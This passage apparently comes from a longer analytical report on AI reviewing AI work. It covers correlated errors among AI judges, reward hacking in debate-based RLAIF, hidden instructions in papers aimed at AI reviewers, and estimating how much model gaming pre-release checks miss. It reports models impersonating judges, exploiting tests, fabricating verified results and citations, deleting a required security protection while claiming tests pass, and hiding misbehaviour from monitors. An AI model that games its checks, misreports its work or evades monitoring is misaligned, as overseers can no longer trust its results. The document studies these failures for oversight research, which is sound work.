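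Monperrus argues that having people review AI-written code is a dead end because the volume overwhelms them and they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, approvals without comments roughly doubled, which fits part of this description. But the weakness of human review doesn't make AI review adequate, since Claude Opus 5.5 also accepted nearly half of the wrong patches that passed the tests.

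It is also unclear whether teams are giving up on human review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked public GitHub projects. The share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had prompted the agent, compared with an equivalent figure of 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's therefore depends on whether that developer counts as independent.

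Less reassuringly, Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the merged pull requests that AI tools had reviewed showed no human activity after the AI review. Some people may have read the code without leaving a trace, or before the AI did.

The third claim is about cost. Monperrus cites evidence that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their time on review, and argues that human comments add less as agents catch more. How much less depends on how many of the faults that agents miss are caught by people. Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in their test, compared with 71.9% for the agent alone, so people would catch about 36% of what the agent missed. That estimate relies on the test's even split between bugs that people caught before merging and bugs they found later. Reviewers who approve almost everything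 would add much less.

Monperrus may well be right about small changes to software where failures do little harm. He doesn't estimate how much harm a missed fault does, so we can't tell from his argument which changes it holds for.

Monperrus's safeguard is that people step in when an agent reports uncertainty or a change is risky. This works only if the agent is uncertain about the faulty changes, and Claude confidently approved the wrong rate calculation all five times. A client could also have people read a random sample of approved changes, which would catch some of these cases and show how common they are. To reduce missed faults, he suggests requiring several agents to agree before a change goes through, which helps only if they don't all miss the same faults.

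## What happens when work is optimised to satisfy an AI reviewer

AI reviewers may well miss the same faults, because models often learn from similar data. A reviewer may also miss a fault for the same reason that the producer made it. These blind spots exist before any optimisation, which causes a separate problem. If a developer trains a model on a reviewer's verdicts, or an author keeps revising until the reviewer approves, the work shifts towards whatever the reviewer gets wrong, and this gets worse as the optimisation continues.

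### When two reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of faults. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m),

where m is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of faults. The second reviewer then helps half as much as an independent one would.

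The second reviewer misses 30% of all faults, but 65% of those that got past the first reviewer (19.5 out of 30). Similarly, when a model checks its own draft before handing it in, the faults that remain are the ones it couldn't detect, and a similar model will probably catch fewer of them than its usual recall suggests.

Most measurements of this overlap come from models that judge answers rather than look for faults. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, mainly asked models whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasting errors.

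Kohli, like Hossain and colleagues, converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. A panel of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The last figure in the table comes from applying the same formula to the forecasts.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
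|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, each chose correctly 91–93% of the time. Two such judges that each err on 8% of cases would both be wrong on 0.6% of cases if their errors were independent, but on 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, as the average correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Hossain and colleagues cite *Great Models Think Alike and this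 Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) for the finding that models make more similar errors as they become more capable.

Some of the overlap in errors may come from the tests rather than the judges. If a trusted label is wrong, every good judge will appear to make the same mistake. Flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the small models, but wrong labels matter more for judges that disagree with only 8% of the labels. Kohli's tests counted the answer most of 100 people gave as correct, and some of the questions were ambiguous. Forecasters can all be surprised by the same event, although *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the usual correlation among human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

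Agreement among many models is still weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel did no better than its best member. With a correlation of 0.39 between judges, even an unlimited number of them would provide no more information than about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.39). Kohli also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 models and found that, on some benchmarks, models agree on wrong answers 60% of the time.

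Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of system that scores work against written criteria. Their errors were correlated too, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The cause could be a flaw the judges share or unwritten conventions that the human raters followed.

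### A weaker reviewer that errs differently

Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. This suggests that a client may do better with a weaker second reviewer than with another strong one.

Suppose the first reviewer misses 30% of faults. If a second strong reviewer also misses 30%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.56, 20.8% of faults get past both. If the second reviewer is weaker and misses 50%, but the correlation is 0.07, 16.6% get past both. This assumes that correlations measured when reviewers choose between answers also hold when they look for faults. The weaker reviewer would probably also raise more false alarms, which someone would have to check.

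The advantage also depends on how the client combines the verdicts. A weak reviewer can only add to the faults found if a single warning triggers a closer look, but weak reviewers can outvote strong ones if the majority decides. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, a mixed panel of eleven models carried far more independent information than the three leading models, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three.

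A client may not know that two reviewers are the same model. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* reports that two Italian researchers, Giovanni Tripepi and Maria Fusaro, received two identical reviews of a paper they had submitted to a journal. Tripepi concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI, and the editor agreed to disregard the reviews and find new reviewers. The publisher Frontiers surveyed about 1,600 researchers, and more than half said they use AI to assess papers.

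### Training against a judge

A judge's blind spots do more harm once its verdicts become the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model trains on another model's verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the solver, on competition mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. The problems had known answers, which the researchers used to measure how often the solutions and the judge's verdicts were right. They kept these answers out of the training except in one comparison run. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, much as a new model might pass an older one that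 a developer uses to train it.

In the simplest setup, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate setup, a critic read the solution and argued against it, and the judge read the solution and the critique before voting. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles with different prompts, so training improved the solver and the critic together.

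Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If the judge accepts a right answers and b wrong ones, and rejects c right answers and d wrong ones, then

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.63. If the judge later accepts 69 right solutions and 28 wrong ones, the solver's reward rises from 75% to 97% while the MCC falls to 0.14.

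With the judge alone, reward kept rising, but the MCC fell and accuracy declined after an early peak. The solver had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used an authoritative tone and sometimes said the problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

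This trick works on any problem, like overwriting the test function in *Steering RL Training* and unlike exploiting the accidental errors in Zhang's Python exercises. When Kenton and colleagues repeated training with a fifth of the data, they found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. A few tasks with an exploitable judge could therefore affect how a model behaves on many others.

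### What the critic added

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the known answers. This gain of two points is small, but accuracy also didn't collapse. That matters more because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so when to stop training.

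Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also pools three judge-only runs and four debate runs, some with different settings. The researchers trained the debating model at a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep it stable, and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower training might by itself have delayed some of the gaming.

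Other results suggest that the critic was useful. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the solver fooled it sooner, and the critic helped. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped further, bringing accuracy almost up to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In early experiments, critics that didn't train alongside the solver produced results similar to or worse than having no critic.

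Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster gaming, because its choices depended on more than correctness. A client who asks an AI judge to pick the better of two drafts could get the same result. Making the solver write short numbered steps also lowered accuracy, perhaps because following the format took effort away from solving the problem.

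### Why the critiques had to be short

The critic earns its reward when the judge rejects a solution, even if the solution is right. It also sees the solution first and can tailor its critique to it. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects right and wrong solutions alike, the solver has little to gain from being right.

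Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalised longer ones. This worked, but the critic still used easy tactics to win. Although it pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capitals. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. One version of its prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but after training it rarely did so, because it received no reward for conceding.

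*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's shorter account of the same research, compares the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. They can accept a critic that lies because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. That is reasonable if the client only wants a better solver, but it doesn't give the client a trustworthy reviewer, since the trained critic attacks good work as well as bad.

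Another team ran similar experiments at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, its solver also became more accurate, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the gaming got worse during training. That team used easier problems, which its model could mostly solve before training. It also limited the length of the model's reasoning, which Kenton and colleagues think was a way to weaken the model artificially.

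The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the difference. Suppose 95% of solutions are right. A critic that only reports real errors can win at most 5% of the time, so it has a strong incentive to bluff. If 30% of solutions are wrong, looking for real errors is much more rewarding. In both experiments, though, the solver improved and the critic tried to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues think the critic will do this unless developers restrict it.

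### From a final answer to a codebase or a report

A mathematics problem has a right answer, which limits how far an argument can mislead the judge. If a critic says that 12 × 13 is 146, the judge can do the multiplication. But to assess a critic's claim that a breakfast report relies too heavily on one trial, the judge has to decide how much weight that trial deserves. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it substantially harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions like this.

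Open-ended work also nearly always has some real fault that a critic could name, such as a missing study or an awkward function, and a judge would have to decide whether it matters. If the judge rewards the critic for every fault, the producer's best response is to make its work hard to criticise. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested often did this when AI reviewers objected, by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

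These problems get worse as the work gets longer. A critic can show in 150 words that a solution drops a minus sign, but may need far more to explain how two features in a 110,000-line program interfere with each other. Raising the word limit would give the critic more room to bluff. The judge could confirm a quotation by searching the code, but it might have to understand much of the program to reject a claim that some safeguard is missing.

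The judge also has to be good enough to follow the argument. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate without training the debaters, and found that it worked better than having a single model argue its case when the judge was above a certain ability level. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models in a related game on long texts and describe a mismatch in incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

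Open-ended work could be easier to judge in one respect, because a client can send back a report for a single false reference, and the judge only has to confirm that fault. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Faulty reasoning can still reach a right answer, so even after a critic found an error, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem. Debate may therefore work better for the parts of a report that a judge can check one by one than for its overall conclusion.

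### Work written for the reviewer

Authors can also optimise work against an AI reviewer without training a model. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026) describes how Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 human reviews of academic papers with Claude Opus's reviews of the same papers. Three former journal editors compared ten pairs of reviews and ranked the AI review higher 87% of the time. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, ranked it higher every time, but its criteria for a good review may be similar to Claude's.

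This is good evidence that AI can write useful reviews, but the authors had submitted those papers to a service that used human reviewers. King and Worthington suggest that some journals could do without routine human reviews. An editor would receive the paper, an AI review generated with the journal's official prompt, and the author's reply. If authors can run the prompt themselves, they can keep revising until the review is favourable. Suppose the reviewer approves a flawed paper 20% of the time, and its verdicts on successive versions are independent. After ten versions, the author has an 89% chance of at least one approval. Some revisions would improve the paper, but the approval alone wouldn't show which ones had.

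A more direct trick is to hide instructions in the paper. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning hid text in papers telling any AI reviewer to include certain phrases, so they could catch people who broke the conference's ban on AI reviews. This caught about 2% of authors, who also had to review papers, and the conference rejected their papers. An author could use the same method to ask for a good review. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports on the wider weakness of such tools.

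Rubrics, which break a judgement into a list of criteria, can make AI judges more consistent, but they also give the producer a list to satisfy. Suppose the charity awards one point for discussing the limits of the evidence and another for considering alternatives to breakfasts. A model could learn to add a stock paragraph on each, whatever the evidence shows. Moya and colleagues cite 2026 work that reproduces reward hacking when models are trained on rubrics. More detailed criteria would exclude some stock paragraphs, but the charity would have to know in advance what a good discussion should contain.

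A stricter structure works well when there is a known list of required actions, which a codebase or a research report does not have. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with simulated phone apps, and compares two checkers on 450 runs that people had labelled. One is a language-model judge. The other is a structured checker that compares each change the agent makes with a list of required actions. It uses a language model only for flexible details such as the text of a message, with added checks against hacking. Only 53% of the runs that the language-model judge accepted were successful, compared with 99% for the structured checker. The structured checker also accepted 95% of the successful runs, while the language-model judge accepted 83%.

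### Can reviewers keep up?

Developers can retrain the reviewer as producers improve, and some evidence suggests this could help. In Kenton and colleagues' simplest setup, almost every solution from late in training contained comments impersonating the judge or the critic. Anyone who read a few would have noticed, and a developer could train the judge to ignore them. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on known answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. The same model learned only slowly to persuade the fixed judge of the right verdict, which suggests that improving the judge directly may work better than giving it a better critic.

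It is hard to find out which verdicts need correcting. A producer in training receives a verdict on every attempt, at little cost, and can learn from millions of them, but the reviewer can learn about a mistake only if someone with better information finds it. The reviewer's own verdicts won't reveal the mistake, as Moya and colleagues proved for any fixed check.

Experiments by Moya and colleagues show that a modest amount of outside information can help a great deal. A small language model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right. After training on the check alone, 99.4% of answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training. With this correction,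 95.2% of answers were correct. The correction makes the gamed answers found in the audits less likely without slowing the rise in the pass rate, so correct answers have to replace them.

That result is encouraging, but the task had one obvious trick, and the audits were always right. If the charity's developer had 1,000 accepted reports, auditing a quarter of them at thirty hours each would take at least 7,500 hours. Fewer audits might be enough, but the experiment didn't test a smaller share. Audits also help only with gaming that auditors recognise.

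Whether training improves correctness also depends on how much of the accepted work is gamed at the start. In a simpler simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose throughout training when 10% of accepted answers were initially gamed, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%. A developer therefore gains more by improving the reviewer before training than by waiting until gamed work is common.

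AI audits would cost much less, but an AI auditor may share the reviewer's errors. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the amount of trusted data needed by more than half.

Each new version of the reviewer is also a fixed target until the next update. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. For tasks without known answers, they suggest measuring accuracy with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. The producer couldn't learn directly from that judge's mistakes. But if the judge shares many of the training judge's mistakes, it will approve much of the same gamed work.

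## What a clean test result before release shows

Before releasing a model, a developer can review a sample of its work for gaming. If reviewers check 300 outputs and find none, the model may rarely game, or the reviewers may have missed gaming in those outputs.

### What 300 clean outputs rule out

If the model gamed 1% of its work and the reviewers caught every case, they would still find nothing in 300 outputs about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A clean result would be less likely at higher rates, so the usual 95% upper bound on the gaming rate after 300 clean outputs is about 1%. For n clean outputs, the bound is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

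Real checks miss some cases. If the check has a recall of r, reviewers find gaming in only a share r · p of the outputs, so the bound on p becomes

3/(r · n).

| Recall | Upper bound after 300 clean outputs | Clean outputs needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 70% | 1.4% | 430 |
| 40% | 2.5% | 750 |
| 10% | 10% | 3,000 |

A quick check with low recall can still be useful if the tester knows what the recall is. Suppose a tester has 600 hours to look for gaming in reports like the charity's. A full check takes thirty hours, so the tester could check 20 reports, and finding no gaming would put an upper bound of about 14% on the rate of gaming. With a two-hour check that has 40% recall, the tester could check 300 reports, and finding no gaming would lower the bound to 2.5%. But the 40% is an average over every kind of gaming. If the two-hour check can't detect some kind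 at all, its clean results don't limit how common that kind is, however many reports the tester checks.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

The calculation assumes the 300 outputs are a random sample of the work the model will do after release. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how much the choice of tasks matters. An early version of OpenAI's o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. A reviewer who checked 300 of those runs would have had a 12% chance of finding no gaming, even if they caught every case. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests this was because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, although the difficulty of the tasks may also have contributed.

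The outputs also have to be independent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually gamed every run, so gaming can depend heavily on the task. If the 300 outputs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the task alone determines whether the model games, they count as only 30 cases, and the bound is about 10%.

Reusing real work can make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the last reply. For coding agents, OpenAI also had to simulate the tools. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried to pick the real trajectory from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, not far from the 50% that a perfect simulation would achieve.

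Past conversations can't show what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

### Three estimates of recall

The formula requires the check's recall, which a tester can estimate by planting known faults. If a reviewer finds 8 of 20 planted faults, the estimate is 40%. With so few faults, though, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 22%, which would raise the bound from 2.5% to about 4.6%.

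Real gaming may also be subtler than anything testers think of planting. METR (2025) assembled MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts that people can use to test monitors. Some of the misbehaviour comes from models that METR told to misbehave, and METR found the rest through odd scores, keyword searches and reading by hand. A monitor's recall on MALT therefore measures only how well it detects gaming that people can request or can already find.

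Testers can instead recheck some of the outputs that passed the usual check, using a more thorough one. Suppose reviewers find 15 gamed outputs among 300, and an expert then studies 30 of the other 285 and finds one more. That suggests the reviewers missed nine or ten, for a recall of about 61%. But one find in 30 is compatible with as few as one missed case or nearly 50, so the recall could be anywhere from 23% to 94%.

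When METR tested o3 on RE-Bench, it first inspected only the runs with suspiciously high scores. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found gaming, and found far more, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't raised the score. Reading every run can still miss cases. METR reports that gaming can be easy to recognise when the model describes its strategy, but that recognising it may otherwise require knowledge of the task and a careful reading of the code.

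A small subsample is weak evidence about recall, the share of gaming that a monitor catches. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote instructions for a model to look for gaming in o3's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 queries. METR received the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones from the rest. The suspicious cases contained reasoning about gaming, which is evidence of precision. But even if all ten random cases were clean, up to 26% of the rest could have contained gaming.

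It is also possible to estimate recall by comparing two reviewers who work separately. Suppose one finds 12 gamed outputs, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 12, so its recall is probably about 50%, and its 10 finds suggest a total of 20. Together, the reviewers found 16 different cases, which leaves 4 unseen. In general, reviewers with a and b finds, m of them in common, suggest a total of

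a · b / m.

This estimate assumes that the cases one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. If there were 20 more cases that neither reviewer could recognise, their counts would be the same, but both would have missed 24 cases instead of 4. The estimate is therefore too low when reviewers miss the same kinds of cases, and AI reviewers tend to miss many of the same kinds.

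METR made a comparison of this kind on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking high-scoring runs found three gamed runs, and an AI monitor found four, including two of the same ones. The formula gives an estimate of six gamed runs in total, which would mean both methods missed one. If they had shared only one run, the estimate would have been twelve. METR didn't use the formula, but concluded from the mismatch between the two methods that it might be missing a significant amount of gaming.

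Recall, the share of gaming that a check catches, is hardest to estimate when a test comes out clean. If two reviewers both find nothing, they have no findings to compare, and a more thorough check that also finds nothing only gives another upper bound on the amount of gaming. The tester then has to take a recall figure from planted cases or from an older model that gamed more openly. The new model's gaming may be harder to spot, which would make that figure too high.

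Testers can at least try to catch a larger share of the cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating, and recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, then having people sort through the flags. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable when they were given the intended solution, because they could compare the model's route with it. Reviewers can't make that comparison for open-ended work, which has no single intended solution.

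### Shortcuts that record their own use

When a test automatically logs the use of planted shortcuts, the tester doesn't need a reviewer to spot it. Roth and colleagues put shortcuts of this kind in 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. Single-player games could contain a hidden file with the solution, or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's instructions and another let the model add to them.

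Across the twelve models tested, shortcuts appeared in 17.2% of trajectories on average, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A clean result on one shortcut was a poor predictor of results on the others. GPT-5.4-mini never opened a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug 40% of the time. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of trajectories but altered them in only 6%.

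Short tests can also miss gaming that starts late. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often discovered the hidden solution only after several games. A model that had used the solution once nearly always used it again. In other experiments, models gamed more when the games were harder, and explicitly forbidding hacking reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it.

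Not every recorded use is gaming. A model may open a file out of curiosity, and the Wordle instructions didn't forbid reading other files.

A tester could adapt the idea to research reports by putting an empty file among the sources and flagging any finding the report attributes to it. This would expose invented evidence but not a report that cites only the favourable trials, because no fixed rule can distinguish a biased selection from a reasonable one.

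### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Sometimes the tests contradict the task description, so any program that passes them violates the description. One agent given such a task deleted a security protection that the description required, then reported that all the tests passed. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) presents a way to find these conflicts before an agent starts work.

One copy of a model writes a formal specification in Lean from the task description and the existing code, without seeing the tests. A second copy translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects them to the specification. If the tests and specification conflict, Lean can confirm that any program that behaves as specified must fail at least one test. A tester can then remove the task, or keep it as a trap in which a pass is a sign of gaming.

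Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 SWE-bench tasks with tests altered to contradict the description. They compared SpecGuard with an AI judge that took the majority of five verdicts, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both.

| | Conflicts found | Conflicts missed | Inconclusive | Sound tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 57.0% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| AI judge | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

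SpecGuard missed far fewer conflicts than the judge because it often gave no verdict, but the judge found slightly more. An "inconclusive" result is useful because a person can then look at the task. Treating every inconclusive task as suspect would catch about 92% of the conflicts, but would also hold back about 24% of the sound tasks. The best detection rate was 72.8%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

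With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51.1% of the altered tasks. A proof is reliable only if the translations behind it are accurate. In a manual audit of 60 proofs from four models, 52 were faithful to the task, 2 were weak and 6 were spurious. Of 22 conflicts that arose naturally in public projects, SpecGuard found 9, missed 1 and was inconclusive on 12.

SpecGuard finds tests that require the wrong thing, but not tests that require too little. SpecBench's visible compiler tests were consistent with the specification, yet a lookup table passed 97% of them. SpecGuard also needs a task description specific enough to determine the right output, and a request for a research report isn't.

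### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing measurement

Undetected gaming distorts measurements of ability as well as of honesty. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks and that METR normally counts cheating as failure. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

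| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

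METR's account of the evaluation doesn't describe how it detected these cases. In 2025, METR used high scores and an AI monitor to pick out runs for people to read, and it mentions improvements to its automated monitors in a later progress report (METR, 2026). It probably used a newer version of the same process for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do and produces a figure far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids both problems but leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Cheating that METR missed probably counts as success in all three rows, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

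METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly. OpenAI had detected overt misbehaviour and told METR about it, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. That inference is reasonable for other overt behaviour, but catching obvious cases is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch subtle ones. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

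A fall in detected gaming can mean that models game less or that the check misses more. Suppose a model games 20% of its tasks, and a check with a recall of 50% finds gaming in 10%. If the check finds gaming in only 1% of the next model's tasks, that model may game 2% of them, with recall still at 50%, or it may still game 20%, with recall down to 5%. According to METR, distinguishing these cases requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't usually have before a release.

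### What OpenAI has published about recall

The GPT-5.6 system card reports OpenAI's tests of how well a monitor could detect particular behaviours from the model's reasoning alone. The score combined recall with the share of innocent cases the monitor cleared. The monitor scored lower on GPT-5.6 Sol than on its predecessor in impossible coding tasks and tasks with faulty tools, mainly because recall fell. In the missed cases that OpenAI reviewed, the model's reasoning often looked innocent, but its final answer, which the monitor couldn't see, could present unverified work as complete.

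OpenAI also tested for false promises to keep working in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made so few that each of its scores was based on only two to five cases, and OpenAI calls the apparent drop in detection highly uncertain. As a behaviour becomes rarer, testers have fewer cases for estimating recall.

OpenAI reports that misbehaviour in internal coding work was more common than with the previous model but still rare. It saw the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one case, the model wrote that it had computed and verified an equation, although its script had inserted the known answer. The low rates count only what a monitor flagged, with no adjustment for misbehaviour the monitor missed. The monitor's highest severity level, for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, has triggered only in synthetic tests, and seeded faults like these may not resemble real ones.

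In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend live monitoring with high recall, but the article gives no figure for recall. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

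Other recommendations would help preserve recall. Developers should track whether models recognise tests and store transcripts where agents can't alter them. They should also stop automatic graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. The guidelines cover training, not release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and was evaluating, before deployment, how reliably monitors could detect unsafe behaviour. It gives the example that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. To get an upper bound on gaming from such an evaluation, a tester would need to know what share of cheating the monitor catches when models don't write down their intention.

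### One case and none

One confirmed case is enough to show that a model games. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes six reports of misbehaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, a model uploaded files to the internet to create citations. A reader who opened the link could find a page that supports the claim, so even the charity's second check, reading the source, might not catch it. OpenAI says the reports don't show how often such misbehaviour happens, but they do show that it can happen.

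Developers can act on a bad result without knowing what share of gaming the check catches. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception than in its predecessor. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. Any gaming the tests missed could only have strengthened the case for holding the model back.

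No number of clean outputs can show that a model never games, so a developer has to decide what rate of gaming would be acceptable. The two-hour check catches 40% of gamed reports, so testers using it would have to review 7,500 reports and find no gaming to get an upper bound of one gamed report in a thousand. That would take 15,000 hours.
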